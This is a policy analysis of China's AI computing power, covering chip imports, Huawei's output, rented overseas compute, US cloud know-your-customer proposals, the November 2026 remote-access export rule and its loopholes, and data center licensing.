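Chinese companies have legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia and AMD since 2020, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every source of Chinese computing power. Almost half of that came from 1.5 million H20s, though measuring in H100-equivalents leaves out the H20's fast memory.

Since the United States opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, the main obstacle to legal imports has been the Chinese government. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

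Beijing was then starting to relax its position. According to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

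Two people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing to approve their import (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Counted in H100-equivalents, this stockpile would be larger than all of China's earlier legal purchases and nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

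Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on October 25. If those sales covered the reported stockpile of 600,000, each chip would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or Reuters' sources overstated the number.

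Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

Some of China's shortage of computing power in 2026 is Beijing's own choice, so American controls don't account for all of it. Beijing first refused to admit the H20 chip. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. He reasoned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China was too short of computing power to turn any away. Washington then offered the much more powerful H200, and Beijing still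 kept most of those chips out. It may be holding out for something better again, but it also seems willing to accept a shortage now in order to depend less on American suppliers.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates from a study of Huawei's plans that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output for the year would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, with an upper estimate of 6%.

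The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought over ten million stacks of it before the American ban of December 2024, and Huawei has been using that stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. The processors in Huawei's earlier chips were often foreign too. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Part of what looks like Chinese production has therefore depended on parts imported earlier.

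Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 750,000 instead use a slower, cheaper type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei designed these chips for the first stage of inference, when the model processes the whole question. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The second stage, writing the answer, needs fast memory, so Huawei can save its HBM for that.

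If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Several things could loosen this limit:

- *More Chinese HBM.* CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expanding quickly. On optimistic assumptions about the whole Chinese industry, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.
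- *Smuggled HBM.* If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's.
- *Other memory.* Huawei could put the slower memory in more of its chips, and better algorithms could reduce the need for fast memory. But Nvidia would benefit from the same algorithms.
- *Stacked processors.* Huawei plans to place layers of circuits on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding, because it can't get the machines to make the circuits much smaller. It will try this on phone chips first, and the first AI chip to use it is due in 2030.

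Huawei also gains less from more memory because its processors are falling further behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte. That would give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much processing power in total. By 2028, the memory gap would shrink to 11 times, but the gap in processing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead overall.

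Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's is a good way to measure who is ahead, but it can give the wrong impression of how much compute China has. Nvidia supplies most of the world, and its output is growing very fast, so Huawei can expand a great deal and still fall further behind. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2026. By ChinaTalk's count, that is almost twice as much as China had ever legally imported. Huawei's small output relative to Nvidia's therefore does not show that Chinese developers lack the compute for any particular project.

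### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk adds up all the sources as follows. The figures are in H100-equivalents and run to roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
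| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. That would be about an eighth of the world's total and, by Epoch AI's figures, slightly less than OpenAI and Anthropic together were using at the end of 2025. Dozens of Chinese companies have to share it.

Computing power rented abroad is the largest item in the table and the least certain. Chinese companies rent a great deal of it in Southeast Asia, where one large cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor serves ByteDance. This was generally legal before the new American rule on remote access in November 2026. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This isn't very convincing, because the chips in a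 training run mostly exchange data with each other, and they are in the same building. China's own limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

China's large data centers are also much smaller than American ones. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but the site is small because Huawei makes so few chips and the ones it makes do less computing per unit of power.

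McGuire calculates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in a year and four companies split them equally, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest in the world at the end of 2025. Even the 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have been enough for two data centers as powerful as that one. The American lead in data centers therefore depends on keeping chips out of China, regardless of which government blocks them.

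### A lag of a few months

The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models with the best closed ones, using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, compared with about six months for the best American open-weight model, from Amazon.

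Other measures give longer lags. On its own general index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity it put the gap at six to seven months in October, one of the findings it collects in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on cybersecurity and found them level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that lag had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

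It is harder to say how the lag has changed since the controls began, because the answer depends heavily on the benchmark and the timing of releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks the Artificial Analysis scores, shows the widest gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model almost ten months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds the smallest gap one month later, when DeepSeek released R1. Because these gaps are extremes, a trend line that starts at either model will be misleading.

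Still, none of these measures shows a gap as large as the one in computing power. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. It argued that this lead would matter more for spreading AI through the economy. Chinese models did not quite catch up, but RAND was right that the gap in models can narrow while the gap in compute stays large.

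### Why the models are so close

The models may be further apart than the benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, compared with four to six on public ones. Those figures will have changed since then, but the difference makes sense because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and a company trying to catch up has a strong incentive to do so. The longer lag in cybersecurity also fits this explanation. The comparisons also leave out any models that American developers have not released to the public. But even doubling Raschka's three months would give a lag of only half a year.

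A better explanation is that training one model takes only a small part of a country's compute. At a realistic speed, 100,000 H100s could have trained Grok 4 in perhaps six months, and those chips provide less than 4% of the compute that ChinaTalk attributes to China. A leading Chinese developer can probably assemble that much, especially with rented chips. A shortage would do more to limit the many experiments that developers run before a big training run and their ability to serve the finished model to customers.

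Smuggled and rented chips supply just over half of the compute in ChinaTalk's table. If the United States had blocked both, Chinese developers would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million. They had many advanced American chips, and the rules allowed them to rent the largest share, so the short lag does not prove that a country can build excellent models without such chips. The table probably overstates the value of smuggled chips somewhat, since Nvidia won't repair them and many arrive in small batches that are hard to combine.

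Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cites serving many users' requests in large batches and running the two stages of inference on separate machines. Developers who arrive a few months late also benefit because a given level of performance takes less compute to reach by then. But American developers can use the same methods, and many of the Chinese ones are public. Efficiency therefore better explains how Chinese companies can stay close than how they could take the lead.

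The same is true of *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of doing this with their models. Distillation saves the follower much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, and chip controls don't stop it because it only requires access to the stronger model over the internet. But it only works once that model is available, so the follower should stay a little behind, which is roughly what has happened so far. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes open models as "in a state of perpetual catch-up", while the best closed models keep taking on new and more valuable tasks.

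The evidence doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed, but only efficiency owes much to Chinese ingenuity under scarcity. Rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation depend on access to American technology that Washington could try to restrict, with varying chances of success.

### Has the policy worked?

McGuire thinks the controls are working and should stay. He sees computing power as the one part of AI in which the United States clearly leads, and Huawei's weakness as proof that China cannot make substitutes for the chips it can't buy. Chinese developers' experience supports him. DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint. It tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The tripling of H200 prices also suggests a serious shortage.

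Critics of the controls reply that they give Huawei a protected market. Before 2022, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, and much of that money can now go to Chinese chipmakers. More users also help Huawei improve its software, which has been one of its main weaknesses. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers could run more of their models on Huawei's chips and report the faults they find, and Huawei could then fix them and design its next chip accordingly. Nvidia built much of its own software lead this way.

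Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are starting to train others. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). About a year earlier, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware.

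The objection is weaker for the near future because Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet existing demand. More customers won't increase its output until it gets more memory and better machines, and other American controls restrict both. The money from those customers could matter more in the 2030s if it pays for Chinese versions of that equipment. It is quite possible that the controls will hold China back for most of a decade and still leave it with an independent chip industry at the end.

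It is also unclear how much of that industry China would have built anyway. Beijing wanted its own chips long before October 2022, and it kept limiting imports in 2026 after Washington had loosened the rules. It may have done the same without any controls, or it may have concluded from the controls that American supplies were unreliable, in which case the controls are partly responsible for the import limits too.

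Settling the argument would require comparing today's China with a China that had never faced the controls. For computing power, a very rough comparison is possible. If Chinese buyers had kept a 20% to 25% share of the world's AI chips, they would own 4 to 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts worldwide. They have about 1.8 million inside China, including smuggled chips. By this estimate, the controls have cut China's stock of chips by more than half. This may overstate the effect, because Nvidia's revenue in China included gaming cards, and the Chinese share might have shrunk anyway as American companies began spending far more on data centers. Without the controls, China would also have rented fewer chips abroad and bought fewer from Huawei.

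For models, even a rough comparison isn't possible, because nobody knows how much another two or three million H100-equivalents would have shortened Chinese models' lag. The chips in Hong Kong may offer a partial test. If Beijing lets a few developers have most of those chips and their models catch up over the following year, a lack of compute was probably holding them back. If the lag stays at about three months, Chinese developers were probably getting most of what they needed from rented chips, distillation and better methods.

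## Making cloud providers identify their customers

A Shanghai company that rents an AI chip in Malaysia sends it data and instructions over the internet, while the chip stays in its data center. American export controls apply to shipments, so for years they largely did not cover such rentals. In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that its rules did not apply to supplying computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

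Chinese companies used this gap when they could no longer buy the best chips. According to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, the October 2022 controls stopped the speech recognition company iFlytek from buying A100s, but it could still rent them through third parties. Later deals were much larger. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026) describes one from December 2025, in which Tencent paid a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a chip that no Chinese company could buy. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia. These arrangements were legal, and would have been legal in the United States too.

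Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists have reported. The upper figure is all the compute on the rental market except what the American frontier developers use. King thinks the truth is much nearer the lower figure. As far as she knows, no provider gives the US government a total.

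### Borrowing a rule from banks

A *know-your-customer* (KYC) rule requires a seller to find out who its customers are before serving them. American banks must identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, watch for unusual transactions, and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

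Under the proposed scheme, a customer renting enough compute to train a frontier model would have to provide proof of incorporation and name its directors and *beneficial owners*, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the compute was for, and report customers with warning signs, such as unexplained funding or close ties to a country of concern.

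Egan and Heim suggested a threshold of roughly the total compute used to train GPT-4. Providers could apply it easily because they already bill by the chip-hour, which converts directly into operations. They would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than a frontier training run or far more. An order large enough to reach the threshold usually goes through a sales team, so the provider already knows something about the buyer.

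Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. Because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, a government could leave small customers alone and act against those with military links or unusually large orders. They thought a ban would prevent this targeting and push Chinese customers toward other suppliers.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy policies and interviews with six companies to examine what providers know about their customers. The table adapts its findings.

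| Information | Examples | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Almost impossible |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
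| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | Providers normally can't inspect it |

A provider therefore knows much more about how much compute a customer uses than about who the customer is. Billing records also put an upper limit on what the customer could have done. A company that rented 1,000 chips for a month can't have used them for a training run that needs 10,000 chips for a month. But the records don't show whether it trained one model or ran a hundred small experiments.

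Measuring how the machines are used can help a provider work out what a customer is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. Software that researchers trained on such measurements told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves, on only a few hardware setups. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Customers could also change the patterns to hide what they are doing.

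The provider cannot tell from any of this what a model can do or what data it was trained on. To find out, it would have to read the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to do. Some newer chips support *confidential computing*, which could let a customer prove one fact, such as that it did not use a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024 such proofs were still mostly at the research stage.

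These limits determine which jobs a government can give to providers. Heim and colleagues list four: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Providers already keep records and close accounts. They could probably verify the size of a training run, but they can't block a particular model on a customer's account without looking at the customer's work.

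### Proposals in Washington

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement that providers report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department proposed regulations to carry out both orders in January 2024.

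The proposal applied to all foreign customers, including those renting a single ordinary server. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run identification programs and establish who the beneficial owners were. The government could also have restricted accounts, or a whole country's access, after repeated use for hacking. Critics, including an advisory committee on telecommunications security, thought such broad checks would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. Heim and colleagues preferred a scheme for the few customers who use compute at frontier scale.

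Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the duty to report training runs. The duty to identify customers came from Trump's own 2021 order, but there is no sign that it took effect. King's account of providers in May 2026 suggests that it had not, and a month later CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) still described the cloud as lacking appropriate oversight.

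Congress has tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Representative Mike Lawler that would let BIS control access to restricted items over the internet as well as their shipment. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. It had not become law by mid-November, when the Associated Press reported on its progress in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

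The House and Senate versions differ in which services they cover. A cloud customer can rent bare machines, rent a platform that manages the training, or use finished software such as a chatbot. The bipartisan Senate version covers only bare machines. A Chinese developer could therefore avoid it by training on a managed platform, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. The brief recommends adding platforms to the bill.

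The House version seems broad enough to cover finished software too. That would let BIS decide which foreigners may use an American AI model, a much greater power than controlling chips. The Commerce Department has already told Anthropic that it needs a license to export two of its models to foreign nationals. IAPS finds it unclear whether existing law also lets the department control use of the models over the internet.

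### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for the Senate, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it amid a dispute with the Commerce Department over how strictly to control chips. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order adopted that term. The term does not mean AI that surpasses humans.

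The rule mostly leaves the 2009 opinion in place and regulates the chips instead of the rental. Its main part, section 744.24 of the export regulations, is an *end-use control*, a license requirement that depends on what someone will do with an item. Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, wants to buy 1,000 H100s and rent them to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The supplier has to consider three things:

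- *The item.* The control covers AI chips and the servers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
- *The customer.* The supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center will serve a company that meets the same headquarters test as for chip sales, which the Singapore subsidiary does. BIS expects suppliers and data centers to investigate indirect ownership and control as well.
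- *The amount.* The control applies above 12,000,000 TPP, and 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could approve the deal on condition that the operator reports regularly on what its customer does.

Splitting the chips among several buildings would not exempt the operator, because the rule adds up the computing power in *linked data centers*, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If the operator first uses the chips for a bank in Kuala Lumpur and later rents them to the Shenzhen company, it needs a license for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export.

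Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". Their existing chips would keep working, but they would have trouble getting the next generation, which a cloud company needs to stay competitive. Some operators may dispute BIS's position on their older contracts. Morrison Foerster calls several of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

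Commercial *recommender systems*, which choose the videos or products that a website shows each user, are exempt because BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to companies like ByteDance, which rents many chips abroad and whose apps depend on recommendations. But the same chips can train a language model, and a cloud provider has only rough measurements for distinguishing the two uses.

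The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. The Johor operator would need this license even if all its customers were Malaysian. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed. This gives Microsoft and Amazon an advantage over local competitors in those five countries. In BIS's summary, the exemption applies only to the country license, so American companies would apparently still need a license to serve the Shenzhen company above the threshold.

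BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. The United States could restrict imports from their countries, require more licenses or lower their status in the export control system, and it could put the companies involved on the Entity List. Malaysia therefore has a reason to check its own data centers, which BIS could not easily inspect itself.

A less noticed part of the rule concerns chip manufacturing. Manufacturers such as TSMC already had to presume that certain advanced processors were restricted AI chips. Chip designers in countries that need a license, now including the five newly added, have fewer ways to show that their processors are not restricted.

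### What 760 chips can do

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each. For the newer B200 it is only about 330 chips. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 760 chips could therefore perform:

760 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

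The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 50 times that amount. A customer just below the American threshold would need 13 months to reach the European one and more than 50 years to train Grok 4.

The threshold is therefore very low if the aim is to stop China from training frontier models on rented chips. It makes more sense if the aim is to restrict running models, which BIS also wants to do, because a few hundred chips can run several copies of a large model. A low threshold also lets the agency see deals while they are still small. However, it will affect many customers who have no plans to develop frontier models. Tan had recommended that BIS examine only clusters big enough for frontier training.

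The deals that prompted the rule are well above the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the threshold if they are B200s. Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to adapt a frontier model but far too small to train a new one. By the calculation above, the cluster could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which would exceed the European threshold but is only about 3% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

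### Ways around the rule

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. This is called *structuring*, and Congress eventually made it a crime. A Chinese developer could similarly rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Each rental would be below the threshold, and no provider would know about the other rentals.

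Splitting the work like this would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. It would work well for running separate experiments, generating training data or answering users' questions. Providers could detect it by comparing their customer lists, but Egan and Heim note that antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. Some operators may also reorganize legally. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

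A customer can also hide its ownership. The rule's test of the ultimate parent is broad, but someone has to find the parent behind a shell company with local directors and a local bank account. Egan and Heim expected such attempts and suggested that officials investigate large customers themselves, which seemed practical because there would be few of them. A threshold of 760 H100s will cover many more. The provider may also be untrustworthy. Megaspeed, a cloud company that serves Chinese customers, is under criminal investigation over suspected chip diversion.

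Another option for Chinese companies is to rent chips in the United States. A sale of chips between two American companies inside the country isn't an export, so an end-use control on exports doesn't apply. Tan warned that blocking only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both. Until it passes, a Chinese company may be able to rent chips in Virginia that it would now need a license to rent in Johor. This would be risky, though, because American intelligence agencies can get information more easily from a domestic provider.

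The rule covers the advanced AI chips that American companies design, but an operator could also buy from Huawei. For now this is a small problem, since Huawei can't make enough chips for China's own market. It could become a serious one in the 2030s if Huawei's production grows and data center operators in Southeast Asia want to avoid American paperwork.

The biggest weakness may be enforcement by BIS. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware rules. The history of bank regulation suggests that enforcement strongly affects compliance. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Cloud providers will probably also wait to see whether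 BIS punishes anyone.

### Costs to providers and allies

Providers will have to do most of the checking and will lose some customers. Tan expects the data center market in Southeast Asia to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity for terms of five to seven years. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If BIS refuses the licenses, operators there will have to find other tenants for data centers they planned around Chinese demand.

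Their governments have further reasons to object, because the United States is telling companies on their soil whom they may serve and threatening trade penalties if enforcement fails. Malaysia or Thailand can hardly refuse while American chips are so much better than the alternatives, but the rule gives them a reason to look for other suppliers.

China may also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In 2025, after Washington extended export controls to companies with majority Chinese owners, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which go into the magnets that weapons makers need. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, so it could do serious damage by restricting exports again.

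Cutting off Chinese customers would also deprive the United States of information. American surveillance law lets intelligence agencies demand data about foreigners from American cloud companies. Tan suggests that this may be one reason Washington left the gap open for so long. He also argues that the government can use this leverage only once, because customers who lose access will build or find an alternative. BIS could restrict some access and still collect some information by granting licenses in return for regular reports, if Chinese companies accepted those terms.

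### A duty that covered American developers

The November rule covers customers from China and other embargoed countries, so it doesn't apply when OpenAI rents Microsoft's machines in Texas. A general know-your-customer duty would include domestic customers, and the US government could use it to learn which American companies were preparing large training runs. Providers might also have to withhold compute until developers showed they had met safety requirements.

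Biden's 2023 order came closest to this. It made American developers report their own large training runs, but nobody independent checked the reports. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to do the checking and thought this would probably require new legislation. The emergency powers behind the rules for foreign customers apply only to dealings with foreigners. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for American developers, lets the government demand information but gives it no clear way to verify the answers.

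Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so these providers would be reporting on customers whose success profits them. Heim and colleagues think such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, so a KYC duty would reveal their training runs only if the law required each company to report on itself.

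## Licensing large data centers and monitoring the chips inside them

To reach a company that runs its own chips, a government has to regulate the data center or the chips themselves. Licensing a data center can mean requiring permission to import chips, which a foreign operator may need, or permission to build and connect to the grid, which almost any operator needs. Both are routine. A government could also require a license to operate any AI cluster above a certain size, whoever owns it, but such licenses are still mostly a proposal.

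### Easier imports in return for inspections

In October 2024, BIS created the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) program for operators in countries where AI chips need a license, except countries under an arms embargo. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an approved operator could import the chips and most other controlled equipment it needed without a new license for each shipment.

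An applicant for this status had to give a committee of four US departments a list of its current and potential customers, its plans for guarding the building and the network, and an estimate of how much compute each use required. It also had to keep prohibited suppliers out of its supply chain. The applicant's government had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure.

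BIS could then add conditions, such as a limit on how much compute the operator supplied to countries of concern. Approved operators had to admit American inspectors and report twice a year on their stock of chips, how they used them and who their customers were. They needed separate permission to transfer the chips to another company, even in the same country. An ordinary export license can carry conditions too, but this program was designed around a continuing relationship with the operator.

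The main penalty is losing validated end user status. In August 2025, BIS announced it would withdraw that status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, which had used an older branch of the program to import chipmaking equipment. Withdrawal makes it harder to get new equipment, but an operator can keep running the chips it already has.

It is unclear how much of the data center program survives. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the program in January 2025 and added stricter security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, along with checks on ownership and staff.

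BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, but Morgan Lewis warned in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the rule had not been repealed and that a later administration could revive it. After a decision by the Government Accountability Office, the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. The security requirements were still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* in August 2026.

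The November 2026 rule then removed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security also amended the part of the regulations that contains the VEU program, but did not mention the program in its summary of the changes. If the program survives, it may be more attractive, because operators in Malaysia and four other countries now need licenses they did not need a year ago.

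### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration has negotiated with some countries directly. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would draw about five times as much power as Amazon's site in New Carlisle. American companies would operate data centers there and sell cloud services across the region. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, including protections against chip diversion. They also agreed to invest in data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

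In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify in its announcement. The terms sound similar to those of the VEU program, but that program's requirements were public, so outsiders could judge how strict they were.

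G42 had already changed its behavior to get American chips. Under pressure from Washington, it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. By controlling access to chips, the United States influenced a foreign company's choice of suppliers and partners without owning any of the company. The 2025 agreements also used this leverage for commercial aims, such as bringing investment to the United States. A government that wants both money and strict security may have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

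### What an operator needs at home

An American company doesn't need an export license to install chips in the United States. The closest thing to a federal rule on large clusters was a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, had to report its location and total computing power. The computing threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s performing 16-bit operations. But the order didn't specify a bit length, so an official could have counted 8-bit operations and argued that about 50,000 H100s were enough to reach it.

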